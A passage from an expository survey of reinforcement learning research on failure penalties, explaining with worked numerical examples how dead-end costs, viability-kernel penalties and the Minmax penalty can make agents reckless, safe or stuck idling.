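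Kolobov and colleagues also consider the case where D is infinite, as it is for the climbers on Everest. Every policy's average cost is then infinite, so they rank policies first by the probability of reaching the goal, and then by average cost, counting only successful runs.

An infinite penalty for missing the goal makes the robot take the careful route, because waiting has no chance of success and is therefore the worst choice. If the infinite penalty is instead for falling into the pit, and waiting has no penalty, the robot never moves. A designer who wants to express that failure is unacceptable has to decide whether failure means missing the goal or falling into the pit.

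The planner finds the probability-first policy in two stages. It first computes P*(s), the highest achievable chance of success from each state s, and keeps only the actions that achieve it. It then computes the expected cost of a successful run by multiplying the probability of each move from s to s′ by P*(s′)/P*(s). For example, suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability, and the chance of success is 0.9 from A and 0.3 from B. The overall chance of success is 0.6, and 0.5 × 0.9/0.6 = 75% of successful runs go through A. The reweighted task has no dead ends, so a standard algorithm can solve it.

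Kolobov and colleagues also tested whether the speed advantage of a finite D depended on their choice of 500. Raising D to 500 million changed solution times by a factor of at most 1.5. Their planner could recognise most dead ends and assign D to them immediately. When they switched this ability off, solution times grew by orders of magnitude because the planner had to raise the cost of each dead end step by step. A reinforcement learning agent usually starts without a way to recognise dead ends.

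In *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems*, Teichteil-Königsbuch (2012) proposed the same ranking and extended it to tasks where some steps earn a reward. In one of his examples, a policy reaches the goal 95% of the time at an average cost of 1.1. Another reaches it only 5% of the time, but its first step has a cost of −1, so its average cost is −0.9. The dead end adds no cost, so minimising average cost selects the policy that nearly always fails. Ranking policies first by their probability of reaching the goal avoids this.

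This ranking ignores the cost of failed runs. In *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends*, Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux (2017) also maximise the probability of success first, but then minimise the average cost of all runs. The two criteria can disagree when failures come early. Suppose two policies each succeed 80% of the time. One takes 30 moves when it succeeds and 5 when it fails, an average of 25. The other always takes 28. Teichteil-Königsbuch's criterion ranks the second policy higher, and the 2017 criterion ranks the first higher.

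### Trading cost against the chance of success

Putting the probability of success first rules out inaction whenever the agent has any chance of succeeding, but it can be wasteful. Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, calls the resulting policies potentially too conservative. Here "conservative" means accepting too much cost for small gains in reliability, whereas in Hudák and colleagues' warning it means giving up reliability to avoid a penalty. Otsubo's remedy is to choose the lowest-cost policy among those whose chance of failure is below a chosen limit.

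Crispino, Freire and Delgado (2024), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for SSPs Under the GUBS Criterion*, compare the criteria by how strongly they rule out inaction. A traveller at home at 11 a.m. must be at the airport by 11 p.m. Leaving now succeeds with probability 0.999, leaving in two hours with probability 0.998, and doing nothing with probability 0. The researchers say a criterion has α-strong priority for the goal if, in every task, the policy it chooses has at least α times the success probability of any other policy.

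Probability-first criteria have α = 1, so the traveller must leave now. Finite penalties and discounting guarantee only α = 0, so for some tasks and settings they make doing nothing the best policy. GUBS, which combines a bounded utility for cost with a constant K for reaching the goal, lets the designer choose α. With a utility range of 1, K = 499 gives α = 0.998, so the traveller may leave now or in two hours but can't stay at home.

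This guarantee assumes that every step outside the goal has a cost, so an agent that never reaches the goal gets the lowest possible utility for cost. If waiting had no cost, as in the robot example, an agent that only waited would get the highest utility for cost instead, and the guarantee would no longer hold. GUBS and a truncation penalty both rule out inaction by penalizing it.

Under GUBS, the accumulated cost that an agent has to track also affects how persistent it is. Freire, Delgado and Reis (2019), in *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability*, use a utility that shrinks exponentially as cost accumulates. If it shrinks by about 10% per unit and K = 1, an agent that has accumulated 50 units of cost can gain at most 0.007 in utility by avoiding further cost, less than it gains from one more percentage point of success. Freire and colleagues prove that the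 agent puts the probability of success first once its total cost passes a threshold, which they show how to compute. The give-up rule, by contrast, ignores past costs.

Roche, Watanabe and Chanel (2026), in *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends*, object that a finite penalty can also make an agent too reckless. In their example, a safe path always reaches the goal at a cost of 20. A risky path reaches it 40% of the time at a cost of 25, and otherwise fails after a cost of 5. With a failure penalty of 10, the risky path has an average cost of

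0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × (5 + 10) = 19,

so it wins, although it is less reliable and its successful runs cost more. The early failures are cheap enough to bring the average down.

This version of the penalty lets the agent give up only once it is in a dead end. Under Kolobov and colleagues' full rule, the agent in this example would never take the risky path. It would give up at the start if D were below 20 and take the safe path if D were above 20.

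Roche and colleagues minimise the average cost of successful runs, subject to a minimum chance of success set by the operator. They prove that, with whole-number costs and a fixed budget, the best policy can be a random choice, made at the start, between at most two deterministic policies. With a minimum of 70%, the robot could toss a coin to choose between its two routes. Any minimum above zero rules out always waiting, because a robot that only waits never reaches the goal.

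One test compared the new method with an older one that combines a minimum chance of success with a failure penalty. A car crosses a road network where a flat tyre means failure unless a spare is at hand, and the longer routes have more spares. With a penalty of 100, the older method reached the goal every time, whatever minimum the operator set. With a penalty of 50, it still succeeded about 94% of the time when the minimum was only 15%. The minimum had little effect because the penalty was determining the policy. The new method's success rate stayed close to the minimum throughout.

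The new method also had lower costs on successful runs, but, as Roche and colleagues acknowledge, it was the only method whose objective measured exactly this quantity. Because a late arrival raises the average cost of success and a failure leaves it unchanged, the policy can score better by failing once a run has become expensive, provided its overall chance of success stays above the minimum.

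## How large a penalty must be to prevent avoidable failure

When the only routes to the target are the two risky ones, a large failure penalty makes the robot wait. Suppose a road around the pit also reaches the target, always in 50 moves. With G = 60, the road gives a return of 10, the direct route 26 − 0.4F and the careful route 18 − 0.2F. All three are equal at F = 40. Any larger penalty makes the road the best choice and raises the chance of arrival from 60% to 100%. A penalty of a million works as well as one of 41, because a robot on the road never incurs it.

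*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this result. If an agent's actions have predictable effects and it can avoid failure, some finite penalty is enough to make it do so, and a larger one does no harm.

### The viability kernel

Failure can become unavoidable before it happens. A car speeding towards a wall may be undamaged but already unable to stop in time. The viability kernel is the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure for ever, so the agent must stay inside it to avoid failing.

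Massiani and colleagues assume that an action taken in a given state always has the same effect, that rewards are bounded and discounted, and that an agent outside the kernel fails within T steps. An agent that fails incurs a penalty p once and earns nothing more. They prove that there is a finite p* such that, for every penalty above p*, an agent that starts in the kernel and follows any optimal policy never fails and earns as much as it would under the best policy that never fails.

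The proof compares staying in the kernel with leaving it. An agent that stays never incurs the penalty, so the value of the best safe policy doesn't depend on p. An agent that leaves incurs the penalty within T steps, which lowers its return by at least γᵀp, and it can collect only a limited amount of reward before then. Raising p therefore makes leaving as unattractive as the designer likes, while the value of staying doesn't change. A sufficient penalty is

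p* = (A + B/γ − V)/γᵀ.

Here A is an upper limit on the discounted reward an agent can collect after leaving the kernel. B is the highest reward for a move that ends outside the kernel minus the lowest reward for a move that stays inside. V is the lowest value of any state in the kernel under the best safe policy.

The guarantee covers only failure, so the safe policy may still not reach the goal. With G = 40, the road around the pit has a return of −10, so waiting is the best policy that never fails, and the robot chooses it once F exceeds 35. The road is better than waiting only when G exceeds 50.

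### Why the required penalty can be so large

Because the formula divides by γᵀ, the required penalty grows exponentially with the time between leaving the kernel and failing. In one of Massiani and colleagues' examples, a robot on a shelf collects reward while it falls off. In a simplified version with γ = 0.9, the robot gets 0 per step on the shelf and 1 per step while falling. The formula then gives a penalty of about 9.8 if the fall takes at most 5 steps, and about 2,150 if it takes up to 50.

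Massiani and colleagues therefore advise penalising the earliest state from which failure is certain. If the episode ended and the penalty applied as soon as the robot left the shelf, a penalty of about 2.1 would be enough. A discount factor closer to 1 also preserves more of a late penalty, but if every step on the shelf gives a negative reward, it can make falling off more attractive by increasing the total of those negative rewards.

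The size of the penalty needed also depends on the other rewards. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range, with a discount factor of 0.6. When the only reward was 1 for being at rest at the target position, any penalty above zero was enough to prevent avoidable failure, because a satellite that fails can't stay at the target and so already loses the reward.

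The next reward function gave a reward of 1 whenever the satellite was near the target position, whatever its speed. This can make learning easier, but it also lets the satellite collect rewards as it passes the target on its way to failure, so the required penalty rose to 111. The largest possible return is only 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5, but discounting reduces a penalty of 111 that is seven steps away to about 3.1. Another reward function, with penalties for high speed and for using the thruster, required a failure penalty of 136 because it made staying safe less valuable.

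In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) derive a similar penalty for self-driving cars, assuming that a car violates a safety rule within H steps of entering a dangerous course of events. The penalty must be large enough that the best possible return from such a course is lower than the worst possible return from driving safely. If rewards are between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, and the terms for their system's learned danger signal are left out, the penalty must be about 22 for H = 20 and 173 for H = 100.

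In 100 test scenarios with deliberately dangerous traffic, their cars crashed 13.2% of the time, compared with 43.8% for cars trained with standard SAC. They also completed more trips (79.6% compared with 46.8%) and drove only slightly more slowly. This is evidence that a large penalty doesn't always produce a timid driver. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the system also let an expert policy take over in dangerous moments during training and learned from what the expert did. The remaining crashes show that a penalty large enough to make an optimal policy safe doesn't guarantee that a trained policy will be safe, although some of those crashes may have been unavoidable.

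### Where the guarantee stops

In a predictable task, an agent can pass right beside a hazard without risk. If its actions can have random effects, the same path may sometimes end in failure. Massiani and colleagues expect, but do not prove, that their result extends to random tasks in which the agent can stay safe whatever happens. They also expect, without proof, that penalties make the policy worse if no state lets the agent guarantee its safety.

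The theorem also doesn't cover the tasks of Hudák and colleagues, who warned that failure penalties make policies too conservative. Agents in these tasks can't see the whole state, so even a predictable move may carry a risk they can't rule out.

A penalty is also a poor way to specify an acceptable level of risk. In another of Massiani and colleagues' examples, the designer allows the agent to take a rewarding but fatal action up to 10% of the time. The best policy always takes the action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every probability of taking the action gives the same return, so maximizing return doesn't lead the agent to choose 10%.

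Even in predictable tasks, a very large penalty can hinder exploration and cause numerical problems, so Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice. Their proof doesn't cover neural networks. It relies on the penalty lowering the values of states outside the kernel without affecting those inside, but a network that learns a very low value for one state may also lower its estimates for similar, safe states. Whether a finite penalty is always enough for such learners is an open question.

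### The Minmax penalty

In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) propose a penalty for tasks with randomness. They call a policy safe if, from every state, it has the lowest achievable probability of ending in an unsafe state, so a safe policy may still fail. Episodes end either at an acceptable goal or in an unsafe state, and rewards are not discounted.

Their formula uses two properties of the task:

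- **Diameter (D)** is the longest average time to the end of an episode, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to finish.
- **Controllability (C)** measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For each pair of policies, find the state where their chances of ending safely differ most. C is the smallest of these differences.

The definition of C must leave out pairs of policies that are equally safe everywhere. Otherwise C would be zero in any task with two perfectly safe routes, and the formula would divide by zero.

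If R_MIN and R_MAX are the lowest and highest rewards in the task, the reward for entering an unsafe state should be just below

min{R_MIN, (R_MIN − R_MAX) × D/C}.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues call this the Minmax penalty. They reason that a less safe policy can gain at most about (R_MAX − R_MIN) × D in other rewards. In some state it also fails at least C more often than a safer policy, so each unit of penalty lowers its expected return by at least C more than the safer policy's. The penalty outweighs the largest possible gain once it exceeds that gain divided by C.

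In the simplest example, the unsafe state is one move away, the goal is two moves away, and each move has a reward of −1. With R_MIN = −1, R_MAX = 0, D = 2 and C = 1, the formula gives −2, which is exactly right because the rewards on the safe route also total −2.

The formula can also give a far larger penalty than necessary. In the robot example without the road, with G = 40 and waiting ruled out, R_MIN is −1, R_MAX is 40, D is 30, and C is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20. The formula gives

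(−1 − 40) × 30/0.20 = −6,150.

Any penalty above 60 makes the careful route better than the direct one. The formula gives a penalty about 100 times as large because it also covers a robot that could collect the goal reward of 40 at every step.

### Is every smaller penalty unsafe?

According to the 2023 paper's theorem, any penalty larger than the Minmax penalty makes the optimal policy safe, and any smaller penalty makes it unsafe whatever the task's other rewards are.

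The second half of the theorem is false when the safe route loses the least reward. Suppose an agent can enter the goal in one move, or take a one-way corridor that leads into lava on the third move. Entering the goal gives 0, and each of the first two moves in the corridor gives −1. D = 3 and C = 1, so the Minmax penalty is −3. If entering the lava gives 0, the theorem implies that the agent will go there. But the lava route has a return of −2 and the goal route has a return of 0, so the best policy is safe without any penalty. The robot example also contradicts this half, since a penalty of 100 is far below 6,150 and still makes the careful route better than the direct one.

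D and C limit how large a penalty any set of rewards could require. This limit is a worst-case bound rather than an exact threshold, so a particular task may need a much smaller penalty.

The 2024 revision of *ROSARL*, by Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, replaces the exact threshold with a lower and an upper bound. It defines the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty that produces safe optimal policies regardless of the task's rewards. A smaller penalty therefore fails for at least one set of rewards but may work for many others. The revision also proves that estimating the Minmax penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently for every task.

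### Learning the penalty during training

Nangue Tasse and colleagues' practical algorithm sets the penalty without calculating D and C. It records the lowest and highest state values the agent has estimated so far. Whenever the agent enters an unsafe state, the algorithm replaces the reward with the lowest value minus the highest, or with the lowest reward seen so far if that is lower. If the estimates have ranged from −8 to 12, for example, the agent gets −20. The most recent version, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), is built around this rule. The rule adds no settings to tune and works with any reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates values.

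The rule has no separate term for C, but randomness can still raise the penalty, because accidents lower the value estimates. The range can only widen, so one badly wrong estimate has a permanent effect. The current penalty can also cause a further increase. If the agent visits a state where its next move is certain to fail, the correct value of that state is minus the current penalty. Once the agent learns this, the lowest estimate falls, and if the highest estimate is positive, the penalty rises again.

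Nangue Tasse and colleagues first tested penalties on a small grid with a goal, a wall and lava. The agent gained 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for each step, and a random action replaced its choice a quarter of the time. They trained Q-learning agents for 10,000 episodes, averaged the results over 70 runs, and compared penalties from 0 to 5. Small penalties produced policies that ended in the lava, while large ones slowed learning. The learned penalty struck a good balance between avoiding the lava and learning quickly.

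Without random actions, a fairly small learned penalty was enough for the agent to avoid the lava consistently. When random actions were more frequent, the agent learned a larger penalty and took a longer, safer path, but its failure rate still rose because it started next to the lava.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues ran a harder test in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach goals without hitting hazards. The robot earned rewards for reaching the goal and for moving towards it. They changed the task so that any collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. They compared four methods over 10 runs each: TRPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm; TRPO with the learned penalty; and two algorithms designed to keep a separate measure of cost below a limit.

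The three learners without the learned penalty earned higher returns but failed relatively often. Their short episodes suggest that they gained reward quickly by taking risky paths. TRPO with the learned penalty failed far less often and still learned to reach the goal, but earned a lower average return. Nangue Tasse and colleagues attribute the lower return to the reward for moving towards the goal, which favours direct paths over detours.

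The two versions of TRPO differ only in the penalty, so comparing them shows that a larger penalty can greatly reduce collisions without making the agent give up. The comparison also shows that caution has some downside, and Nangue Tasse and colleagues describe the resulting policies as very risk-averse. They suggest smaller penalties for less serious failures, so that breaking a vase doesn't count as much as hitting a baby. The 2024 version of their paper adds that the agents reach their goals when doing so doesn't compromise safety.

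### Why a sufficient penalty can still lead to idling

ROSARL's theory assumes that a policy that might never finish has an infinitely bad return, which excludes idling from the options the agent compares. The safest policy is then the most reliable way to finish, which for the robot is the careful route.

If waiting is free, the same penalty has the opposite effect. At G = 40 and F = 6,150, the careful route has a return of 2 − 0.2 × 6,150 = −1,228, so the robot waits, which is also the only policy that never ends in the pit. In any task where idling is free and every attempt carries some risk, the policy least likely to fail is to make no attempt.

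Raising the goal reward G doesn't solve this problem if the designer also follows the Minmax formula. For this robot, the formula gives a penalty of 150 × (G + 1). The robot stops trying once the penalty exceeds both 1.5G − 25, the limit for the direct route, and 4G − 150, the limit for the careful route. The Minmax penalty exceeds both limits for every positive G.

Safety Gym doesn't satisfy ROSARL's assumption about idling either, since a robot that stands still for a whole episode earns no reward. The agents may have kept moving because they could learn low-risk paths, or because the learned penalty was much smaller than the theoretical one. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

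*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues) gives a related result for random tasks without using a penalty. A safety filter replaces any action that might take the agent out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe whatever happens. The paper proves that an agent trained with a perfect filter can do as well as the best policy that never fails. In its Safety Gymnasium tests, agents with a filter had no safety violations during training and performed at least as well as agents without one. In the robot example without the road, however, either route could end in the pit, so the filter would block both, and the best policy that never fails would again be to wait.

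To rule out idling, the designer can make never finishing the worst outcome of all. Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2023), in *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, do this for agents that combine several learned tasks. They start with a small step cost and multiply it repeatedly by a number that is at least as large as the longest detour an agent might need to avoid bad regions. With a step cost of 0.1 and a multiplier of 50, the penalties in their proof are

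- 5 for a step in an undesired region,
- 250 for ending in the wrong place,
- 12,500 for ending in one of the worst places,
- 625,000 for never finishing.

When actions have fixed effects, as the proofs by Leahy and colleagues assume, a multiplier of 50 makes the penalty for one step through an undesired region equal to the penalty for 50 ordinary steps. The agent will therefore take a detour of up to about 50 steps to avoid that step. Leahy and colleagues found that a smaller multiplier is usually enough in practice and makes learning faster.

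### When the agent also gets a bonus for randomness

*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) proves that no finite penalty can make the optimal policy perfectly safe when the training algorithm adds an entropy bonus, as SAC does, because the bonus gives every action some probability, including fatal ones. A large enough finite penalty can still reduce the probability of fatal actions below any level the designer chooses. It can also make the policy's most likely action safe in every state of the viability kernel, so a designer can train with randomness and then use only the most likely actions.

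The required penalty grows with the temperature, the number that multiplies the bonus. For example, if a safe action is worth 0 and a fatal one −10, raising the temperature from 1 to 10 increases the chance of the fatal action from about 0.005% to 27%.

Once the penalty is large enough, a higher temperature tends to make the agent more cautious. On a grid beside a cliff, an agent has four safe moves when it is away from the edge, for an entropy of up to ln 4 ≈ 1.39 per step, but only three at the edge, for at most ln 3 ≈ 1.10. The entropy bonus therefore favours paths further from the cliff, even if they take longer. Massiani and colleagues warn that a very high temperature can stop the agent from reaching the goal if the only way there is risky.

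Researchers tested this trade-off on a simulated pendulum that started upright. The reward encouraged it to lean to 40 degrees, but its motor was too weak to hold that angle, and falling past 90 degrees incurred a penalty of 90. All the agents leaned towards the target without falling. Those trained at higher temperatures stayed closer to upright and coped better with noise added to their actions.

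In Hopper, with a penalty of 500 for falling, higher temperatures also made the robot hop more slowly but withstand more noise. As the temperature rose, some robots still learned to hop forward, while others learned to stand still and collect the reward for staying upright. Every run used the same penalty, so the penalty alone can't explain why some robots stood still. Standing still earned a steady reward with little risk of falling, and the entropy bonus made it even more attractive.

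## Why learning can end in a more timid policy than the rewards call for

An agent can avoid attempting the goal even when its rewards favour trying. Training has then produced a policy that earns less than another available policy would under the same rewards.

Suppose the robot has only the direct route, its moves cost nothing, and the rewards are G = 40 and F = 30. An attempt that succeeds with probability 0.60 is worth

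0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 30 = 12,

and waiting is worth 0. The break-even probability is 30/70, or 43%, so a robot that succeeds 60% of the time should always try. A learning algorithm may still teach it to wait.

### Failing before learning to succeed

The robot succeeds 60% of the time only after training. Before that, it may fall on almost every attempt. If it succeeds 5% of the time, an attempt is worth 0.05 × 40 − 0.95 × 30 = −26.5, so waiting is better at that stage. The algorithm compares the returns the robot gets now, which don't include the value of practice.

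Suppose each attempt raised the robot's chance of success by one percentage point. It would need 38 attempts to reach the break-even probability, and its expected returns over those attempts would add up to about −515. An algorithm that responds to these losses makes the robot try less often, so it also improves more slowly. Without a failure penalty, even an attempt with a 5% chance of success has an expected return of 2, so the robot has a reason to practise from the start.

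Knox and colleagues examined a published driving reward that returns 0.8 for a completed trip, −1 for staying parked until the time limit, and −10.1 for a crash halfway. Under this reward, driving is better than parking only if the car completes more than 83% of its trips. A car that could eventually exceed 83% may learn to stay parked long before it reaches that rate.

*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can happen in a driving simulator. The cars gain 1 for reaching a destination and lose 0.75 for each collision or departure from the road, the same ratio as the robot's 40 and 30. A crash doesn't end the episode, so one car can collect several penalties. Cars that drive at random hit a road edge far more often than they reach their destination. The value network can then underestimate future rewards, and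 the algorithm lowers the probability of actions that led to penalties, such as accelerating. The cars may end up standing still because that keeps them on the road.

Cornelisse and colleagues suggest encouraging more random exploration early in training, so that the cars also experience some successes. Another option is to remove crashed cars from the simulation without penalizing them. A car that crashes then loses only its chance of reaching the destination, and most early attempts score 0 instead of a negative number.

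Cornelisse and colleagues' own cars did learn to drive with the penalties in place. After a billion training steps, 99.8% of cars reached their destination in 10,000 unseen traffic scenarios. Only 0.14% stayed on the road and avoided crashing but failed to arrive, so very few can have frozen. The researchers didn't compare penalties of different sizes, and their account of freezing is a warning to other designers, not a measured result.

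*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) tested whether the timing of a failure penalty matters. It trained agents with a separate value estimate for each part of the reward, and these estimates showed that the failure penalty had much more influence early in training than the reward for forward movement. The researchers then raised the weight on failure gradually from 0.01 to 1, instead of keeping it at 1 throughout. Over 10 trials, the agents with the gradual penalty made more forward progress in the first 200,000 updates. This comparison isolates the penalty's timing, but it covers only early training, so it can't show whether the agents with the constant penalty would have remained timid.

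Penalties for inefficient or rough movement can cause the same problem. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that a four-legged robot could learn to stand still because this reduced several penalties at once. The researchers started the penalties at zero and increased them slowly, so the robot learned to walk before the penalties became large.

Ending the episode at every crash can also give the agent less practice with difficult situations. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026) let a simulated robot collide a few times before its environment reset, so it could retry a difficult arrangement of obstacles. Robots allowed these collisions reached target success rates with less experience, and low collision limits helped most consistently. The study concerns the speed of early learning, so it doesn't establish that immediate resets leave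 the final policy timid.

### An option the agent stops trying

Even a robot that already succeeds 60% of the time may stop trying after bad luck. Suppose it doesn't know its chance of success, so it keeps the average return from its attempts, starting at zero. Waiting always returns 0. The robot picks the option with the higher average, or chooses at random if they are equal.

If the robot's first attempt fails, it records −30 and never tries again. This happens to 40% of such robots. Others succeed at first but stop after later failures, because their average reward turns negative whenever fewer than three in seven attempts have succeeded. In total, about 59% of the robots eventually give up on an option worth 12 on average.

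With F = 0, a failed attempt records 0, the same as waiting, so the robot will eventually try again. Its first success makes the average positive, and later failures can never bring it back to zero. Removing the failure penalty solves the problem completely here only because moves have no penalty of their own. If the moves in an attempt also subtracted 10 from the reward, a first failure would record −10 and the robot would stop trying.

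A robot that overestimates the value of an attempt keeps making it and so corrects the error, whereas an underestimate can persist because the robot stops trying. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call the resulting bias the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. They show that any process that repeats what has succeeded is biased against risky and unfamiliar options. Adapting more slowly or less precisely reduces the bias, but it also means staying longer with options that really are bad.

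For example, suppose the robot chooses between trying and waiting with probabilities proportional to exp(estimate/10). If one failure lowers its estimate for trying from 0 to −30, it tries again 5% of the time, compared with 43% if the estimate falls only a tenth as far, to −3. Slower learning doesn't help a robot that always picks the option with the higher estimate, because −3 is still below the estimate of 0 for waiting.

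Many learning algorithms explore with an ε-greedy rule, which usually picks the action with the best average reward so far but picks at random with a small probability ε. Haupt and Narayanan (2022) prove in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* that this rule can favor safe actions even though it doesn't take risk into account. In their main case, one action always gives a reward of 0, and the other gives a random reward that averages 0 and is equally likely to be positive or negative. If ε shrinks towards zero slowly enough that exploration never stops, the probability of choosing the safe action approaches 1.

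When the risky action is better on average, the rule eventually settles on it, but this can take a long time. Haupt and Narayanan simulated a risky action with rewards between −1 and 1.2, averaging 0.1, and a safe action with a reward of 0. The preference for the safe action persisted well into the simulation. They set ε to 1/t in round t, so the algorithm makes only about 10 random choices in its first 10,000 rounds and has few chances to correct a low early estimate of the risky action.

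They also prove that a bonus for actions the agent has seldom tried removes the bias. The bonus works like the high starting estimates that make Q-learning explore. Giving more weight to results from actions the agent was unlikely to choose also removes the bias when there are two actions, but it did not in their simulation with three.

Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* shows that the bias remains even when a learner samples a disliked option less often instead of avoiding it altogether. PPO is exposed to this problem because it learns from the current policy's recent attempts. Once the policy rarely sets off, those attempts provide little evidence about whether setting off would now succeed.

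### Random actions near a hazard

Exploration can make a safe route look dangerous. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* illustrates this with the cliff-walking task, in which a fall gives a reward of −100 and the agent picks a random direction on a tenth of its moves.

The textbook compares Q-learning, whose update uses the highest estimate in the next state, with SARSA, which uses the estimate for the action the agent actually takes next.

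In the cliff-walking task, Q-learning values each state as though the agent will make no more random moves, so it learns the shortest path, along the edge of the cliff. SARSA's estimates account for the random moves, so it learns a longer path further from the edge.

On the shortest path, 11 of the 13 moves start from a place where one wrong direction leads over the cliff. If the agent has a 2.5% chance of going in that direction on each of these moves, about 24% of crossings include a fall. A path one row farther from the edge is only two moves longer, and a single slip no longer causes a fall. Q-learning therefore falls more often during training and gets a lower average return, although it has learned the best path for an agent that makes no random moves.

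SARSA's caution is correct as long as the random moves continue. If the designer turns them off after training, the longer path wastes moves. Reducing the random moves gradually during training lets both algorithms learn the path along the edge.

A failure penalty can make a robot stay where it is instead of taking this kind of detour. Suppose a route of 10 moves, with no step penalty, is safe for a robot that follows it exactly. During training, each move has a 10% chance of being random, and half of random moves send the robot into a pit. Its chance of getting across is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With a goal reward of G = 40 and a failure penalty of F = 100, the route is worth 40 without the random moves and about −16 with them. An algorithm that includes the random moves when it evaluates the policy, as SARSA and PPO do, will favour waiting.

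### How a penalty can spread to safe states

As Massiani and colleagues warned, a neural network that learns a very low value for a fatal state may also undervalue similar, safe states.

Suppose a safe ledge is worth 20, and any change to the estimated value of the pit beside it shifts the ledge's estimate by 30% as much. Lowering the pit's estimate by 10 reduces the ledge's estimate from 20 to 17, still better than waiting, which is worth 0. Lowering the pit's estimate by 100 reduces the ledge's estimate to −10. If the robot then avoids the ledge, it collects no experience that would correct the error.

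*Imagined Potential Games* (2024) describes behaviour that fits this explanation. Its agents had to pass one another in a narrow hallway, and a high collision penalty could make them avoid a wide area around each obstacle. That area covered the whole hallway, so an agent might never enter the hallway, even to reach its goal at the other end. The paper doesn't support this with a comparison of different penalties, and uncertainty about where the other agents would move could also have made the agents keep their distance.

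### The button-press study

The clearest evidence that a large penalty can stop learning before it reaches a better policy comes from a simulated robot arm. In *Trajectory First*, Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025) trained the arm to press a button on a box. It earned reward for approaching and pressing the button and lost reward for touching any other part of the box. The penalty depended on the force of the contact, and a collision didn't end the episode.

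The researchers used Domino, a method that trains several policies together and rewards them for solving the task in different ways. They ran it with five random seeds, training five policies over 2.5 million steps in each run. With the ordinary collision penalty, Domino's policies pressed the button, but those in the same run often used the same part of the arm.

Braun and colleagues then raised the collision penalty substantially. Domino's policies stopped touching the object altogether, and their final returns were near zero.

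Pressing the button was still worthwhile under the raised penalty, but Domino failed to learn it. The evidence comes from a second method trained with the same penalty. This method first searches over complete, smooth arm movements without training a network. It then trains its policies with SAC, as Domino does, but takes half of each training batch from the best movements it found. All of its policies pressed the button. They earned less than they had with the ordinary penalty, but much more than Domino's policies earned by staying away from the box.

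Braun and colleagues tested only one raised penalty and don't give its size, so their result can't show how large a penalty has to be to make policies timid. Domino's reward for variety may also have contributed to the timidity. Domino requires each policy to earn at least half of the best return so far, which is easy when no policy has pressed the button. An algorithm that trains a single policy for the task alone might have done better.

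Exploration noise had a similar effect at the ordinary penalty. When Braun and colleagues added random changes to the network's weights, the arm often hit the box during training, and the final policies tended not to press the button. Domino had learned to press it under the same rewards without this noise.

In another of their tasks, the arm moved a rod through a maze, and most of Domino's policies took safe routes around the whole group of obstacles. The reward formula included a collision penalty of 100, but the researchers limited each step's reward to between −1 and 2. A collision could therefore lower the reward only to −1, and doubling the penalty would have changed nothing. So the size of a penalty in the formula can be a poor measure of how strongly it affects training.

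### Raising a penalty fifty times

In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) varied a collision penalty and recorded collisions separately from arrivals at the goal. A simulated arm had to reach a goal behind two pillars. The pillars stood in roughly the same places in every episode, but the arm couldn't observe their width or their small movements. The arm could pass through them, but it received the penalty for every step it spent inside. An episode ended when the arm reached the goal or after 100 steps.

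Hao raised the penalty from 0.2 per step to 5 and then to 10, twice the bonus of 5 for reaching the goal. In a separate version, Hao kept the penalty at 0.2 but also penalized the arm for coming within 80 millimetres of a pillar or rising above its top. Hao trained every policy with pillars 30 millimetres in radius and also tested it with wider ones.

| Training reward | Runs | Reached the goal without a collision | Closest distance to a pillar | Same success measure, 55 mm pillars |
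|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 0.2 | 30 | 92.5% | 9.6 mm | 9.5% |
| Penalty of 5 | 10 | 94.8% | 9.9 mm | 8.8% |
| Penalty of 10 | 10 | 90.2% | 17.3 mm | 18.0% |
| Penalty of 0.2 and charges for coming close | 30 | 94.3% | 47.9 mm | 89.4% |

The larger penalties didn't make the arm give up. One likely reason is that waiting was penalized too. Each step carried a penalty of 0.05 plus the distance to the goal in metres, so standing still for 100 steps at 0.3 metres from the goal adds up to a penalty of about 22 after discounting.

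The policies may still have become somewhat less persistent at the highest penalty. At the original pillar width, raising the penalty from 0.2 to 10 reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 6.5% to 1.0%. But the share that timed out without a collision, calculated by subtracting collisions and safe arrivals from 100%, rose from about 1% to about 9%. Most of the avoided collisions may therefore have become timeouts instead of safe arrivals. However, there were only 10 runs at this penalty, so one run that never learned to reach the goal could account for the whole increase.

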